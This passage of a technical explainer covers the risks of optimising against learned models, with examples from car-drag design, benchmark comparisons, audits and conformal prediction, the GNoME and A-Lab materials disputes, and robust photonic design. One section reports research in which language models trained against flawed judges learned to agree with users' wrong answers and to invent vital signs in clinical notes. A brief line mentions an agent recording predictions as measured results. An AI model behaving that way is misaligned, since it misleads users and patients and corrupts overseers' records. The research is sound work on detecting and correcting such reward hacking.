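The correction raised the time per car from 53 seconds to 3 minutes and 12 seconds, which is negligible next to a flow simulation. It depends on what the flow-matching model learned about realistic cars, and at ambitious targets it still changed the style of some bodies, giving one SUV a profile more like a sedan's. When the researchers described chairs with only 256 numbers, the new method was no better than competing methods. With fewer dimensions, the search was already less likely to drift away from real chairs.

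### Training the model to rank designs

Ordinary training penalises some errors that don't change which design the model ranks best, such as predicting every drag coefficient 0.010 too high. Fadhel, Tran and colleagues (2026) point out in *Black-Box Optimization From Small Offline Datasets via Meta Learning with Synthetic Tasks* that adding a constant to a function does not move its optimum.

A *ranking loss* therefore scores only the order of the designs. If body A has less drag than body B, a common version is

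loss = ln(1 + exp[(m(A) − m(B)) / w])

where w sets how large a difference counts as clear. With w = 0.001, predicting 0.291 for A and 0.289 for B gives a loss of 2.13. Swapping the predictions, which puts the bodies in the right order, reduces it to 0.13. Adding 0.010 to both predictions changes nothing.

*Gradient matching* keeps the sizes of the differences as well. For two designs x and x′ with results y and y′, it minimises

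[(y′ − y) − (m(x′) − m(x))]²

The difference m(x′) − m(x) is the sum of the model's slopes along the line between the two designs, so training on this difference also trains the slopes that a gradient search will follow. The method needs plenty of data. On a test function with four variables, Fadhel and colleagues found that the error in the slopes grew sharply when they trained on a small fraction of the 8,000 samples.

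A ranking model learns the order of known designs, but the search needs the order of designs that are better than any of them. The model's output also has no units, so it can rank one body above another but cannot predict whether the drag coefficient is below 0.290. Engineers therefore need a second model to enforce a limit or compare a gain with its cost.

### Conservative training

Another approach is to find the designs that the model is likely to overrate and lower their predictions during training. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, introduced the best-known version. Their formula assumes that higher values are better, so let m now be the predicted reduction in drag. Training minimises

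½ · mean of (m(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + α · [mean of m(x̃) − mean of m(xᵢ)]

where xᵢ are designs from the data with results yᵢ, and x̃ are designs that an optimiser finds by climbing the current model. The first part is the usual prediction error. The second grows when the model predicts more for the optimiser's designs than for real ones, and α sets its weight.

One round of training works as follows, with reductions in thousandths of the drag coefficient:

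1. Draw two simulated bodies with true reductions of 4 and 6. The model predicts 5 for both, so half the mean squared error is 0.5.
2. Start from each body and take 50 gradient steps that raise the predicted reduction. The model now predicts 15 and 21 for the two new bodies, an average of 18.
3. Calculate the total. With α = 0.5 it is 0.5 + 0.5 × (18 − 5) = 7.
4. Change the network's weights slightly to lower the total. This pushes the predictions for the new bodies down and those for the simulated bodies up, while the squared error holds the latter near their known results.
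5. Draw more bodies and repeat. The model has changed, so the optimiser finds different weaknesses.

The method doesn't require simulating the new bodies. It lowers the model's predictions for them whether or not those predictions are too high, so it also penalises designs that really are better.

After training, the search starts from the best design in the data and again takes 50 steps, so it stays within the distance over which training has curbed the model's overestimates. The model still overrates designs if α is too small, and the search never moves beyond the data if α is too large. Trabucco and colleagues fix the largest permitted gap between the two averages and have the program adjust α to meet it, so they don't have to set α by hand for each task.

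They also prove that, with a large enough α, the average prediction for the designs the optimiser finds is no higher than their average true performance. The proof assumes, among other things, that true performance changes gradually with the design. Because the guarantee covers only the average, the model can still overrate a single design, and a search for the best prediction will tend to choose that one.

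### How the safeguards compare

Most comparisons of offline methods use *Design-Bench*, a public collection of tasks such as designing DNA sequences, superconductors and robot bodies. Each method receives a fixed set of mostly poor designs. In the scores below, 0 and 1 are the worst and best designs in the full dataset, part of which the benchmark hides from the methods. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization*, compare 25 methods on five of the tasks. These are the results for the safeguards above:

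| Method | Four-legged robot "Ant" | Robot "D'Kitty" | Superconductor | DNA, length 8 | DNA, length 10 | Average rank of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best design provided | 0.565 | 0.884 | 0.400 | 0.439 | 0.467 | – |
| Gradient search alone | 0.273 | 0.853 | 0.510 | 0.969 | 0.646 | 12.0 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.306 | 0.875 | 0.508 | 0.985 | 0.633 | 11.8 |
| Ensemble, worst prediction | 0.282 | 0.884 | 0.514 | 0.979 | 0.632 | 11.6 |
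| Conservative training | 0.916 | 0.949 | 0.460 | 0.953 | 0.644 | 10.3 |
| Gradient matching | 0.933 | 0.952 | 0.504 | 0.824 | 0.655 | 8.7 |
| Ranking loss | 0.920 | 0.958 | 0.509 | 0.977 | 0.655 | 4.8 |

On the Ant task, gradient search alone produced robots far worse than the best one it started with, and the ensembles barely helped. Conservative training fixed this but did worse than gradient search alone on superconductors. On the DNA tasks, gradient search alone already worked well. The ranking loss did well on all of these tasks, which suggests that much of the harm comes from the model learning to rank designs in the wrong order.

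These scores make every method look better than it is, because each one submits 128 designs and the benchmark reports only the best. A carmaker would need 128 simulations to find that design. The table does not show how good a method's first choice is, which matters more when there is money for only one prototype.

Some of the judges are learned models too. *Uncertainty Aware Quality-Diversity Optimization For Offline Biological Sequence Design* (2026) explains that a network trained on the hidden full dataset stands in for laboratory experiments. In the 2021 tests by Trabucco and colleagues, a random forest judged the superconductors. A method can therefore score well by finding designs that the judge overrates. *Generative Refinement for Low-Budget Black-Box Optimization* (2026) reports a further bias in three tasks. The judge was trained on designs visited by the evolutionary method CMA-ES,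 so its training data are dense where CMA-ES searched and sparse elsewhere.

A faulty task can also distort an average. In 2021, conservative training averaged 0.985 over seven tasks, against 0.852 for the next best method, an ensemble. Much of that lead came from Hopper Controller, a task that involves choosing 5,126 network weights to make a one-legged robot hop. *Towards Universal Offline Black-Box Optimization via Learning Language Model Embeddings* (2025) leaves this task out because of a fault in how the task rescales designs, and notes that other recent papers do the same. Without Hopper Controller, the 2021 average for conservative training falls to about 0.81, against 0.79 for CbAS, a method that steers a generative model.

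### What a fixed dataset can teach

Qian and colleagues raise a more basic doubt about whether a fixed dataset contains enough information to find a good design. They review proofs by Eric Balkanski and colleagues that, for some problems, no method can reliably find a good solution from a reasonable number of samples. This holds even though the problems are easy to solve when new measurements are available, and a model can predict their values accurately almost everywhere. One proof covers convex functions, which have a single valley and are normally among the easiest to minimise. For some convex functions with values between 0 and 1, no method can guarantee a result much less than 0.5 above the minimum unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of variables. The location of the minimum depends on a hidden pattern that ordinary samples almost never reveal. These functions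 were designed to be difficult, and drag may be far easier to minimise.

Qian and colleagues then show that, for several types of problem, the model only needs to be accurate along the path the optimiser takes. For a convex function and a gradient search of T steps, the result is worse than the optimum by at most

(G + ζ)D / √T + ζD

where G is the steepest true slope, ζ is the largest error in the model's slopes along the path, and D is the width of the permitted range. Taking more steps shrinks the first term but not the second. If tail height may vary by 60 millimetres and the slope is never wrong by more than 0.0001 per millimetre, a long search ends within about 0.006 of the lowest drag coefficient.

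The path depends on the model, so engineers cannot know ζ without measuring the true slopes along the path. Qian and colleagues' method builds likely paths from the existing data. From each design it moves to a similar one with a comparable or better result, preferring the direction in which an ensemble of ten networks predicts improvement. Where the networks disagree, the choice is more random. A diffusion model learns these paths and extends them towards better scores than any in the data. The method had the best average rank on Design-Bench, 3.1 out of 25, and the highest score on two of the five tasks. The researchers acknowledge that their theory inspired the method but does not guarantee that it works.

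### Checking the outputs that the search will favour

A few new reference evaluations of the right designs can help more than any of these safeguards. Suppose a model underestimates the drag coefficient of one body in 1,000 by 0.050. A random sample of 100 bodies has only about a 10% chance of including one of these. But in a pool of 10,000, the ten bodies with the lowest predicted drag will nearly all be ones the model underestimates, so simulating a few of them will reveal the problem.

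*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea for language models. Developers often train a language model to score well with an automated judge because expert reviews are expensive. The paper examines which outputs experts should review so that developers can correct the judge before training starts.

Their answer, *envelope sampling*, starts from the outputs that a model trained against the uncorrected judge would produce. Let q(x) be the probability of output x under that model. In a simplified form, the method draws x for review with a probability proportional to

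q(x) / [q(x) + k(1 − q(x))]

where k is a number between 0 and 1. It is smaller when the judge may be further from the truth or the training pushes harder. With k = 0.05, an output with a probability of 0.9 is about 50 times as likely to come up for review as one with a probability of 0.001, instead of 900 times. This matters when the judge overrates several kinds of bad output. The one it overrates most would otherwise take up nearly all the reviews.

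In one experiment, a language model answered quiz questions after the user stated a wrong answer, and a judge rewarded agreement with the user. Optimising against the judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 37.7%. Correcting the judge with 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers left the error rate above 33%, while using 256 labels from envelope sampling reduced it to 2.1%. Collecting a label for every possible answer took about 450 draws with envelope sampling and more than 14,000 without it.

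In another experiment, researchers trained a model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, including those with invented vital signs such as blood pressure. The researchers corrected the judge using only eight labelled notes. When they used ordinary notes for this correction, 19.8% of the trained model's notes contained three or more invented vital signs. When they used notes from envelope sampling, the share was 1.0%, compared with 1.6% before training. The reference labels came from a larger language model instead of physicians, so that model's errors remain in these results.

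The theory assumes that the judge is not too far from the truth, which developers usually cannot verify. Dandapanthula and colleagues did not test physical designs. A carmaker could try the same approach by simulating some of the car bodies that a trial search produces, including a few less favoured ones, and retraining the drag model on the results before the real search.

### When the best design is unfamiliar

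A safeguard that keeps the search near the data can also exclude the best design. In the tail example, stopping at 10 millimetres, where the data end, gives a drag coefficient of 0.297. The best possible is 0.296, and following the straight line to 60 millimetres gives 0.312, so the limit gives up 0.001 to avoid a loss of 0.015. But if the drag kept falling along the straight line, the same limit would give up an improvement of 0.015. The two curves are almost identical over the range of the data, so a little noise in the simulations would make it impossible to tell which is right, and no offline method can make the best choice in both cases.

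Results on the Ant task show that unfamiliar designs can be much better than familiar ones. In Qian and colleagues' comparison, CMA-ES searched an ordinary model without any of these safeguards and reached an average score of 1.712, far above the best robot in the full dataset. The safeguards in the table, apart from the ensembles, reached 0.916 to 0.933. But CMA-ES's scores varied greatly between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.754, and on D'Kitty it reached only 0.725, well below the best design provided.

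Fadhel and colleagues try to make searches outside the data more reliable instead of avoiding them. They fit Gaussian processes with different settings to the data to create artificial functions that resemble the real one near the known designs. A network learns the slopes that these functions have in common, then trains briefly on the real data. With small datasets, this produced better designs than the competing methods. The method relies on the real function being smooth, at least near its best designs.

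How cautious the search should be therefore depends on the consequences of a failed design. If the next step is a simulation, a carmaker can run the search at several levels of caution and simulate a design from each. With ten simulations, it might test seven car bodies similar to those in the data and three that differ more. If one of those three fails, the carmaker has used only one simulation, and the result shows how far the model can be trusted for changes of that kind. If the next step is a prototype for a crash test, the cautious design is usually the better choice.

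## Checking how far the model's choices can be trusted

Before a carmaker relies on a drag model, it needs to know how often the bodies the model ranks first will have more drag than predicted. Engineers usually test a model by setting aside some simulated cars at random, training it on the rest and reporting its average error on the cars it has not seen. This average does not measure the error on the top-ranked bodies, because a search returns the body with the lowest predicted drag, and a random sample contains few bodies like it.

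### How rare errors reach the top

Suppose the model underestimates the drag coefficient by more than 0.005 for a fraction p of all bodies. The champion of a random pool of N bodies can be one of these overrated bodies only if the pool contains at least one, so

probability of an overrated champion ≤ 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model overrates 0.1% of random candidates (p = 0.1%), the chance that it overrates its champion is at most 1% for a pool of 10 bodies, 10% for 100 and 63% for 1,000. Ma and Zhao proved that some models reach this limit, but others stay far below it. In one of their tests, a cautious model overrated 4.8% of random candidates but practically none of its champions, so a test on random candidates would have rejected it. A test on random candidates can guarantee that at most 1% of champions from pools of 100 are overrated only if it shows that p is below 0.01%.

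### Predictions propose, measurements certify

Under the rule Ma and Zhao propose as a remedy, engineers may use predictions to choose which design to evaluate next, generate candidates or train further models, but they may base conclusions, such as which design is best or what drag to report, only on reference evaluations. If they also calculate their error bars from these evaluations alone, their conclusions are correct with the chosen confidence however bad the model is, and the only harm a bad model can do is waste evaluations.

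A program that treats predictions as measurements can become confident in a wrong answer. Suppose body A has a drag coefficient of 0.290 and body B has 0.300, but the model predicts that B has the lower drag. The program stores each prediction as if it were a wind-tunnel reading and narrows its error bars each time. Eventually the error bars no longer overlap, and the program ranks B as better even though neither body has been measured. The agent Sara risked the same mistake when it recorded predictions as results.

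In a test of tuning a machine-learning program's settings, a search guided by a good model reached the target quality after 94 evaluations, compared with 204 for random search. A search guided by a deliberately biased model did worse than random search for most of the 340 evaluations. The biased model never led to a false report, because the search program recommended only settings it had measured.

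Proving that a design is the best available takes far more evaluations. With 1,152 settings and noisy evaluations, certifying that the chosen setting was within 5% of the best took about 480,000 evaluations on average. Most of these were needed to distinguish between settings that were almost equally good. Engineers usually just want to know that the chosen design is good, which takes far fewer evaluations.

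### Auditing the champions

Ma and Zhao's audit repeats the search itself:

1. Draw a pool of candidates in the same way as the real search will.
2. Take the candidate that the model ranks first.
3. Run a reference evaluation on it, and record a failure if the model overrated it by more than the tolerance.
4. Repeat with a new pool.

If a fraction q of champions fail, the chance that n in a row pass is (1 − q)^n. For q = 5% and n = 59, this is 4.8%. So if 59 champions in a row pass, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% fail. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 passes in a row. To allow for one failure at the 5% limit, engineers need to test 93 champions, and they have to decide this in advance, because the 95% confidence would not hold if they continued the audit until it passed.

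Checking random bodies can require about a thousand times as many evaluations as checking champions for the same assurance. With pools of 1,000 bodies, the failure rate among random bodies, p, must be below about 0.005% to keep the champ“s failure rate under 5% in the worst case. Confirming this would require testing about 60,000 random bodies without a failure. At Jaguar Land Rover's old rate of 50 evaluations a day, that would take more than three years, while testing the 59 champions needed for the same assurance would take just over a day.

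The same counting works for a gradient search if each round is a complete search from a random starting point and if the real searches start the same way. It gives no assurance about a search that starts from one hand-picked body.

A related audit needs no tolerance. The engineers evaluate 120 champions and note the 12th-highest drag coefficient, say 0.294. They can then be 95% confident that at most 20% of future champions will have more drag than that. This holds for any model, but a poor model will give a higher figure, such as 0.310, from which the engineers can see that the model is not much use.

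Neither audit can show whether the pool contained a better body than the champion. To find out, the engineers can also evaluate one new random body in each round and count how often it clearly beats the champion. For pools of 100, this method takes at least 5,990 evaluations to guarantee a nearly optimal choice in 90% of searches. Ma and Zhao proved that no other audit can give this guarantee with substantially fewer evaluations in the worst case.

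### Results of the audit experiments

Ma and Zhao compared this last audit with R² on their 432 fitted models, checking how well each measure matched the quality of the designs that the models chose from pools of 100. With a very large number of rounds, the audit's rank correlation with that quality was between 0.89 and 0.99, as expected, because an audit with so many rounds measures search quality almost directly. The result for 120 rounds, or 240 evaluations, is more relevant to practical use. The correlation was still between 0.80 and 0.94, while that of R² fell as low as 0.33.

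They also measured how many evaluations an audited model saves. The task was to find neural networks in the top 1% of a collection of 15,625. Random search needs about 100 evaluations for each one it finds. About a quarter of the model's champions from pools of 100 were in the top 1%, so the model needed only four, a 25-fold saving. But this leaves out the 200 evaluations for training and the 120 for the audit. With those included, the saving depends on how many designs the engineers want:

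| Good designs wanted | Evaluations per good design | Saving over random search |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16.8 | 6-fold |
| 100 | 7.2 | 14-fold |
| 1,000 | 4.3 | 23-fold |

The audited model breaks even at about four designs, so a carmaker that wants only one body would do better to use the evaluations to search for it directly. Ma and Zhao also acknowledge that Bayesian optimisation, a stronger method than random search, could close part of the gap.

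The proofs apply to any kind of design, but nobody has yet measured these savings on physical objects. A carmaker would have to run a simulation for each of its 120 audit champions.

### When an audit expires

An audit covers one trained model and one way of producing candidates. A retrained model needs a new audit because it can make different errors and rank a different candidate first. Conservative training does not replace an audit. In one test, two models had the same design and the same conservative training method, but one performed well while the other overrated 11.6% of random candidates and 30% of the top-rated candidates from pools of 100.

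A change in the candidates also matters, though its effect can be gradual. Ma and Zhao mixed more and more weak candidates into the pools of 12 audited models. The audits' guarantee was that at most 20% of champions would fall below a stated quality. The first model to exceed that limit did so when the mix of candidates had changed by about a fifth, with 22% of its champions falling below the stated quality. Repeating the audit restored the guarantee in all 48 cases. A carmaker that moves from saloons to pickup trucks should also repeat its audit. In an online search, the model is refitted after every result, which makes the previous audit invalid, but the engineers evaluate each chosen design anyway.

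Engineers would save money if they could spot a bad model without new evaluations. For linear models, the distance between the top ten candidates and the training data was almost enough to do this, ranking a bad model above a good one 97% of the time. For boosted decision trees, it did so 35% of the time, which is no better than guessing with only seven bad models in the sample.

When a model fails its audit, the most efficient repair is to evaluate the candidates it ranks highest and correct those predictions first. In tests with artificial errors, 50 to 530 of these corrections were enough, while 6,400 corrections to randomly chosen candidates never were. Dandapanthula and colleagues likewise found that experts should review the outputs a search is likely to select.

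The original training data should be more varied. On a difficult artificial problem, a model trained on randomly chosen designs needed 600 evaluations to pass the strictest audit, while a model always trained on the designs it currently ranked highest needed 1,800 because its training data included too few bad designs.

### Conformal prediction

An audit gives a failure rate for the model's choices as a group, while *conformal prediction* puts a limit on the error of each prediction. Suppose engineers keep 99 simulated cars out of the training data and calculate the error y − m(x) for each, which is positive when the model underestimates the drag. The 90th smallest error is 0.006. If they draw another car in the same way, its error is equally likely to take any place when all 100 errors are sorted. It therefore has a 90% chance of being at most 0.006, so a predicted drag coefficient of 0.287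 has an upper limit of 0.293.

In general, for n cars and a permitted failure rate α, the engineers use the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method works for any model and any distribution of errors, provided the new car is *exchangeable* with the 99 others, meaning that any of the 100 could equally well have been the new one. A champion is not exchangeable with the others, because the search picked it for its low predicted drag.

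Ma and Zhao tested how much this matters by calibrating limits on 120 random candidates, allowing a failure rate of 20%. Across 16 combinations of model and task, the limits failed for 12% to 23% of new random candidates, about as intended. For champions, the failure rate ranged from 0% to 99%. Their own audit, which used the same number of evaluations, failed for at most 15% of champions in every combination.

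Fannjiang and colleagues, in *Conformal Prediction Under Feedback Covariate Shift for Biomolecular Design* (2022), extended the method to designs that a model has helped to choose. The basic correction gives each car a weight,

w(x) = how often the search proposes x / how often x occurs in the data

so that cars resembling the search's proposals count for more. Over the data the weights average 1. If the new design has a weight of 20, its share of the total is about 20 / (99 + 20) = 17%. Its error is unknown and could be arbitrarily large, so with 17% of the weight on it, no finite limit can hold with 90% confidence. With 99 cars, this happens for any design that is more than about 11 times as common in the search as in the data.

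This correction works when the 99 cars were not used in training. If engineers train on all their cars, the search depends on the same data they use to judge the model's errors. Fannjiang and colleagues call this *feedback covariate shift*. Their method recalculates each car's weight from how likely the search would have been to propose that car if the new design had replaced it in the training data. This lets engineers train on every simulation, but they may have to retrain the model many times.

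The guarantee holds only if engineers know how they sampled the training designs and how likely the search was to propose each new one. This is feasible when a program draws protein sequences at random with known probabilities, but an ordinary gradient search has no such probabilities. The guarantee also covers only one design drawn from the search, so selection bias returns if engineers draw 1,000 and keep the one with the best prediction. Ma and Zhao recommend a newer method by Jin and Ren (2025), which covers top-ranked candidates, over their own guarantee against overrated designs when the newer method's assumptions hold. One of those assumptions is that the evaluated candidates are exchangeable with those in the pool.

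### GNoME: 2.2 million predicted crystals

An audit and a conformal limit both assume that the reference evaluation is correct. Two materials science results published on the same day in November 2023 showed how much depends on that evaluation.

The first came from Google DeepMind. *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) described GNoME, a group of graph networks that predict a crystal's energy. A crystal counts as stable if no mixture of other known crystals with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The researchers generated more than a billion candidates, mostly by swapping elements in known crystals. They used the networks to select the most promising ones, calculated the energies of those with a quantum-mechanical simulation, and added the results to the training data for the next round.

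Over six rounds, the share of selected crystals that the simulation confirmed as stable rose from under 6% to more than 80%. This measure suits a model used to select crystals because it covers the ones the networks chose. Compared with earlier databases, 2.2 million structures were stable, and 381,000 of them remained stable when the researchers also compared them with each other.

Here the model proposed crystals and the simulation confirmed them, as Ma and Zhao's rule requires. But the simulation confirms only that a crystal's calculated energy is low. When the researchers repeated the check with a more accurate formula, 84% of the crystals with two or three elements still passed. The strongest experimental evidence is that 736 of the structures matched crystals that other scientists had made independently. DeepMind's announcement, *Millions of new materials discovered with deep learning*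 (Merchant and Cubuk, 2023), uses "discovered" more broadly than most chemists would.

### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

The second result came from the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that it had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. The targets came from the Materials Project, an older public database of simulated crystals, and DeepMind's data served as a cross-check, although Ma and Zhao describe the laboratory as guided by GNoME's rankings.

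The robots mixed powders, heated them and measured each product by X-ray diffraction. Atoms in a crystal scatter X-rays into peaks at certain angles, and the pattern of peaks depends on how the atoms are arranged. Machine-learning models used each pattern to identify the compounds in the product. A program then confirmed the result by *Rietveld refinement*, which adjusts a model of the crystal until its calculated pattern matches the measured one. A recipe counted as a success if the target made up more than half of the product.

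Robert Palgrave of University College London soon pointed out "very serious problems" with the analysis, according to Chemistry World, and Leslie Schoop of Princeton offered to work on a fuller review. The result was *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. The review covered 43 compounds, including two that the Berkeley team had obtained by regrinding and reheating samples by hand. In 36 of the 43, the target supposedly made up more than half of the product. Leeman and colleagues found at least one of four problems in 35 of those 36:

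| Problem | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The fit to the measured pattern is very poor | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit is not the predicted one | 8 |
| A known disordered version exists, and nothing shows that the atoms are in the predicted order | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

The most common problem comes from how databases describe crystals. In many real compounds, two elements share positions at random, as Juelsholt pointed out for MatterGen's tantalum chromium oxide. The simulations behind the Materials Project cannot place a quarter of a nickel atom at a position, so the database contains only ordered versions. An ordered version of a well-known disordered compound can therefore look new.

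One target, Mg₃NiO₄, had magnesium and nickel atoms in fixed positions. That arrangement should produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured pattern lacks it. The atomic spacing also matches a random 3:1 mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide, which chemists have studied for many years. Five other targets were ordered versions of lead-antimony compounds first reported in the 1980s and related to Naples Yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

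Leeman and colleagues had to convert published plots back into numbers, and they do not claim that their own fits are definitive. Their argument about novelty is stronger than their fits, because a pattern is not evidence for a new compound if a known one explains it equally well.

### The correction

VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reported an early reply from Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group. He conceded that a human could do a better refinement and said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory can achieve.

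The formal correction, *Author Correction* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), followed in January 2026. In it, the team explained that "new" meant new to the laboratory's prediction system, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been included in the training data by mistake. They refined the patterns for the other 40 by hand, confirming 36 and classing four as inconclusive. Independent reviewers assessed the new analysis.

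The corrected article is now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, without the word "novel". It reports 36 successes out of 57 targets, or 63% instead of 71%. A success can now be either the ordered compound or a partly disordered version of it. For each of the 36, the team says that no satisfactory fit is possible without the target. (These are not the same 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues counted.)

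In its correction, the team concedes the critics' main point, since the paper no longer claims that the compounds are new to science. The two sides still partly disagree about whether the laboratory made what it set out to make. The broader definition of success resolves the objection about disorder for that question, but not the objection that mixtures of known compounds explain some of the patterns. The team rejects that explanation for all 36, based on its manual analysis. The team had the original data, and reviewers checked its analysis, so 63% is probably a fair estimate of how often the laboratory made its target in some form, though not of how often the targets were new.

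The mistake was in the certification step. The measurements were real, but the programs that drew conclusions from them had calculated the expected patterns from predicted structures, which left out disorder. Ma and Zhao note that experts had to re-examine the laboratory's results to find the problem, and that a better accuracy score would not have exposed it.

The dispute is only indirect evidence about GNoME, though Leeman and colleagues found similar cases in the small part of its database they examined. The A-Lab's failures also show how little a stability calculation guarantees. Calculated stability had no clear relation to whether the lab succeeded in making each of its 57 targets. Slow reactions caused 11 of the 17 clear failures, and two of the missing compounds appeared after the extra grinding and heating.

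### Reading diffraction patterns in 2026

Automatic refinement is still difficult. *Fantastic Scientific Agents and How to Build Them* (2026) explains that R_wp, the standard measure of misfit in refinement, can mislead. A wrong structure can fit well if it has enough adjustable parameters, and a correct one can fit badly if the program describes the shape of the peaks poorly. R_wp is usually 5% to 15% for laboratory data.

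*Combining physical models with dynamically acquired experimental information* (2026) describes a self-driving laboratory for battery materials. For one sample, the automatic refinement had a misfit of 14.5%, compared with 6.8% for a manual refinement. Both values are within the usual range, so the misfit alone would not have revealed a problem. The automatic routine also estimated an average purity of only 78% for samples whose patterns showed no sign of impurities.

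Language-model agents can now run these refinements. In one test in *AutoXRD* (2026), GPT-5.6 Terra scored 19 out of 20 for separating two compounds in a pattern. Another language model graded the work using the results of numerical checks and a reference solution that named the correct compounds. A laboratory looking for new materials has no such solution to compare with.

Laboratories therefore still use human experts for the final check. In *The Precursor Genome* (2026), a dataset of reactions from the A-Lab, experts reviewed the automatic results and refined the pattern by hand where the program had identified the wrong compound. For *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026), a diffraction specialist checked every result and tested whether other compounds could explain the pattern, the check that Leeman and colleagues had found missing.

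## Building the design and testing it in the world

A design that passes a new CFD run can still disappoint, because the run repeats the simulator's own error and leaves out the factory and the road. The finished car drives through real air, and its dimensions differ slightly from the drawing. Let x + δ be the dimensions that the factory actually produces, c the conditions on the road, such as crosswind, and c₀ the conditions in the simulation. The error in the predicted drag of one finished car is then

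m(x) − f(x + δ, c) = [m(x) − s(x)] + [s(x) − f(x, c₀)] + [f(x, c₀) − f(x + δ, c)]

Manufacturing and use add a third range of error to those from the learned model and the simulator. A wind-tunnel test of one prototype shows the combined error for that body on that day, but not how much the drag varies between copies.

The deviation δ also grows as the car ages, because springs sag and lower the ride height, and underbody panels work loose. The simulation leaves out some conditions, such as a roof rack or snow packed around the wheels. These don't affect the optimiser's choice of design unless somebody adds them to the score.

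### Margins for designs that sit on a limit

Optimised designs tend to sit exactly on a limit. Suppose engineers want the lightest rod that carries a given load with a stress of at most 200 megapascals (MPa). A thinner rod is lighter, so the search keeps thinning it until the predicted stress is 200 MPa. If the prediction errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10 MPa, the real stress exceeds the limit half the time. A rod sized by rule of thumb might have a stress of 150 MPa, so an error of 10 MPa would do no harm.

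The remedy is to aim below the limit, at

target = limit − zσ

where σ is the standard deviation of the error and z depends on the risk that the engineers accept. For the rod, the stress is the load divided by the cross-section, so a lower target requires more metal:

| Predicted stress (MPa) | Chance of exceeding 200 MPa | Extra metal |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | none |
| 190 | 16% | 5% |
| 184 | 5% | 9% |
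| 177 | 1% | 13% |

These chances apply to a single rod that nobody selected for its low prediction. Suppose a search compares ten different rods, all with a real stress just above 200 MPa and with independent errors. Each has a 5% chance of a prediction of 184 MPa or less, so the chance that at least one appears to pass is about 40%. The margin therefore has to cover selection bias as well, and the best way to set it is to use the prediction errors on designs that earlier searches chose.

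A part that must meet several limits also needs more care. If a design sits exactly on three limits and the errors are independent, it meets all three only one time in eight.

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the learned model has an error of 10 MPa, the simulator has one of 8 and variations in thickness cause one of 6, the total is √(100 + 64 + 36) ≈ 14 MPa, and the target for a 5% risk falls from 184 to 177. This formula doesn't apply to an error that is always in the same direction. If the simulator underestimates the stress in every rod by 8 MPa, engineers have to subtract the full 8 from the target.

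Aviation rules use a simpler method. The structure of an airliner must generally withstand 1.5 times the largest load expected in service, which would limit the rod to 133 MPa and make it 50% heavier than one allowed to reach 200 MPa. This factor also covers errors that nobody has estimated. Engineers have to include it in the limit before the search starts, so that the optimiser doesn't remove it as spare strength.

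### Optimising for variation

A margin protects a design after the search has chosen it. *Robust optimisation* includes the variation in the search itself. Instead of minimising f(x), it minimises the average over K versions of the design,

(1/K) Σ f(x + δₖ, cₖ)

where each version has slightly different dimensions and conditions. A stricter form minimises the worst of the K results.

Suppose two mirrors for a light chip differ in how well they tolerate errors in the width of their holes:

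| | As drawn | Holes 10 nanometres too wide | Holes 10 nanometres too narrow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror A | 99% reflected | 90% | 90% | 93% |
| Mirror B | 98% reflected | 97% | 97% | 97% |

An ordinary search chooses A, while a robust search chooses B under either rule.

Optimised designs are especially exposed to such errors. In an ordinary design, a small error in a dimension is as likely to help as to harm. At the bottom of a valley it can only harm, and if the error has a standard deviation of σ, the average loss is about

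½ f″(x) σ²

where f″ is the curvature of the valley. For the raised tail, with a curvature of 0.00002 per square millimetre, a manufacturing spread of 3 millimetres adds only 0.0001 to the drag coefficient. In a valley 50 times as sharply curved, the same spread would add 0.0045, more than the whole gain from raising the tail.

Testing 20 versions of every design is usually impractical when each simulation takes two days, but easy with a learned model. Averaging over nearby versions also smooths out false valleys narrower than the manufacturing spread, which gives some protection against model exploitation. It doesn't help with errors that extend over a wide region, such as a straight-line fit that keeps falling beyond the data. The model must also correctly predict small differences between nearly identical bodies, and its average error on very different test cars is a poor measure of how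 well it does that.

### Photonic chip components

Photonic chips carry information as light instead of electric current. Their components split light by wavelength or guide it from one channel to another. Engineers traditionally design these components by starting from a familiar shape and adjusting a few dimensions. In inverse design, they specify where the light should go and use a gradient search to determine, point by point, where the material should be. The results look like irregular patterns of holes and ridges.

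*Inverse-designed photonics for semiconductor foundries* (2019), a Stanford paper, noted that researchers had struggled to use inverse design to produce devices that factories could make reliably at scale. The Stanford team had a commercial factory make four silicon components, including a wavelength splitter and a three-way power splitter, and showed that they worked.

In August 2026, a team from Harvard and the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light described three kinds of component made of silicon nitride, a material that loses little light: wavelength splitters, mirrors, and sorters that separate light by its spatial pattern. Each is about 500 times smaller than a conventional design, according to *Algorithm-Designed Photonic Circuits Beyond Human Intuition*, an announcement by Harvard's engineering school (SEAS). The team's search accounted for minimum feature sizes and manufacturing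 variations. "Inverse design becomes practical when fabrication realities are built into the optimization," said Kiyoul Yang, who co-led the work.

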